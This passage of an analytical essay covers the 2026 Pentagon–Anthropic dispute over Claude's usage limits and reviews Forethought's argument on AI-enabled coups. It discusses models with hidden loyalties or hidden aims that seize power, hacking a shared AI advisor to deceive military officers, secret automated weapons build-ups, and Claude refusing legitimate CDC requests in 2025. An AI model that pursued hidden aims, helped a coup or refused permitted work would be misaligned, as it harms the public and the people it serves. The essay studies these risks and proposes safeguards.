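The Pentagon, one of the most powerful buyers in the world, came to fear such a supplier in early 2026. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that all Pentagon AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

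Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February Hegseth gave it three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or possibly use a wartime production law to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Within days Hegseth had formally excluded it under two laws that let the Pentagon keep risky technology out of its systems.

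The Pentagon's reasons came mainly from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses press reports in the court file to identify the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that he did not object to Claude's use in the raid.

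Amodei said publicly that military decisions belonged to the Pentagon, not private companies, and he offered to help it move to another supplier. He objected to autonomous weapons partly because of concerns about their reliability. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) quotes his view that AI without proper oversight can't be trusted to show "the critical judgment" of professional troops. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

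Two courts reached different results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. She noted undisputed evidence that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, and cannot see what the military asks it. A deployed model does not change by itself, and the Pentagon and cloud companies test each new model before use. The limits on military use were only contractual, so Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

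On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the exclusion under the other law, which defines a supply-chain risk more broadly (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. He thought the dispute over the operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Anthropic said it had no kill switch. According to Bot Mutiny, the court answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The majority accepted that Anthropic meant well but held that its motives did not matter.

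Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had aimed the law at deliberate, deceptive sabotage, and Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis from a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns that the ruling could let the government coerce its suppliers. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, sides with the government and argues that the military can't plan properly if an essential AI supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

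On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

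The Pentagon's fear of depending on Anthropic for future models was more reasonable than its fear that the company would switch Claude off in the middle of a battle, which little evidence supports. A force whose enemies keep adapting will want new versions, and it will need the developer's cooperation to get each one. Medieval lords depended in a similar way on vassals who brought their own weapons to war.

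A private buyer would be in a weaker position than the Pentagon, which could test each model thoroughly, threaten to compel its developer and turn to other suppliers. A mine owner could use a model that anyone can download, so nobody could withhold it from him, but it would usually be less capable and he would still need someone to adapt it to his machines. The maker of the machines could also refuse to repair or update them, as Boston Dynamics does when customers misuse its Spot robots.

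### Objections and replies

A state will normally have more machines than any private buyer. Forethought replies that a coup doesn't have to defeat the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene. But those other forces often stay out because their officers are waiting to see who will win, as Russian generals did during Wagner's mutiny. Machines ordered to defend the government would have no careers to protect, so they might react faster than those generals.

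The paper gives two answers to this. One company might get so far ahead that numbers no longer mattered, or a plotter might deceive the officers who command the state's forces. If most officers took advice from the same AI system, someone who had hacked it could tell all of them that the coup had already won. Naunihal Singh made much the same point about plotters' use of radio stations. Relying on one AI system would be a serious weakness, but an overwhelming lead seems less likely for now, because the three companies that led in April 2025 still compete closely. The state's advantage is probably decisive against an ordinary private buyer, but would be much less so against an AI company with a long lead.

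AI systems might also refuse unlawful orders, as soldiers sometimes do. They can already refuse requests. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude declined some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic then worked with the agency to fix the problem. Those refusals got in the way of legitimate work, and the supplier could change them, so a refusal is only as reliable as the people who train the model. Forethought points out that employees of AI companies already use versions with few safeguards, and that today's military systems follow instructions and leave legal judgments to their human operators. It wants future systems to refuse orders to take part in a coup, but expects commanders to be reluctant to let a machine decide what is legal. A clever plotter could also prepare a legal argument that the machine would accept.

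Hackers, including those working for the state, could take over a private robot army, though Forethought treats hacking mainly as a way for plotters to seize the state's weapons. According to news reports cited in the California case, the National Security Agency, which does much of America's electronic spying, began using Mythos in the spring of 2026. A buyer whose machines all ran the same software could lose all of them to a single flaw.

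The machines might not pursue the buyer's aims, either. At the hearing in May, Katsas called Claude "still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Government lawyers have conceded that it is no riskier in this respect than other AI models. Forethought accepts that AI with hidden aims might help a plotter to win and then take power from him. Machiavelli warned rulers about able captains for much the same reason. This danger would deter a careful plotter who knew about it, but an overconfident one might go ahead anyway.

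The factories would be hard to hide because they use a lot of electricity and need deliveries of metal and chips. Forethought replies that automated factories would have no workers who could warn the authorities. Recruits have exposed earlier plots, including Simon Mann's. But the company in Forethought's example operates openly. It is so large that the government is already trying to break it up, and it conceals only what its factories could quickly start making. The government would therefore know well in advance that the company was powerful, but might have very little warning of an attack.

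Finally, robots may be able to seize a capital without being able to govern it. A swarm of drones would not have helped the men who killed Haiti's president in 2021 take over his government. Forethought replies that AI could also do the work of officials and ordinary employees, so strikes and civil disobedience would lose their force. If AI could do all that, a ruler would need far less from his people. But it would have to run hospitals, ports and tax offices through a crisis in which many people wanted it to fail, which is much harder than carrying out a surprise attack. This objection is very hard to answer with today's machines.

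### Safeguards

Forethought proposes several ways to limit who can command armed machines. It says military systems should follow the law, and no single person should control enough of them to stage a coup. Orders could pass through several officials, or need approval from several senior ones, possibly with a judge able to veto them. Militaries should use AI from more than one company, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's models could not affect every weapon. Independent auditors should have access to the models and their training data so they can look for such loyalties. Before armed forces deploy autonomous weapons widely, they should use the best available AI to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

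Most of these rules concern the state's weapons. The one that matters most for private force would bar companies from developing advanced AI-designed weapons without substantial government oversight. This would address the secret build-up directly, but inspectors would have to watch general-purpose factories and robots as well as arms makers, because the imagined company makes no weapons until the last moment.

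Forethought admitted that a determined leader could remove many safeguards, but hoped that contracts would be harder to get around, since a government can't change an AI company's terms by itself. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how limited this protection is. The Pentagon could not make the company change its terms, but it could exclude the company and buy from others. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. Using several suppliers protects a military from one company's hidden loyalties, but also makes it easier to replace a company that refuses to help with something dangerous.

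For this reason, some campaigners want the limits written into law. *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War’s ultimatum* (2026), by the head of the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, argued that people's safety should not depend on a company's internal policy. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) took the Pentagon's decision as a sign that the department was unlikely to keep meaningful safeguards voluntarily, and called on governments to strengthen the rules.

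Laws would be harder to drop than contract terms, but officials would still have to enforce them. In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one reader raised the possibility that leaders might use the danger of a coup as an excuse to put allies in charge of AI companies. Governments have done something similar with guard units, which they have often created to protect themselves from coups and then used against their opponents. A regulator that a president could appoint and dismiss at will would provide little protection against that president, though it might still stop a private company.
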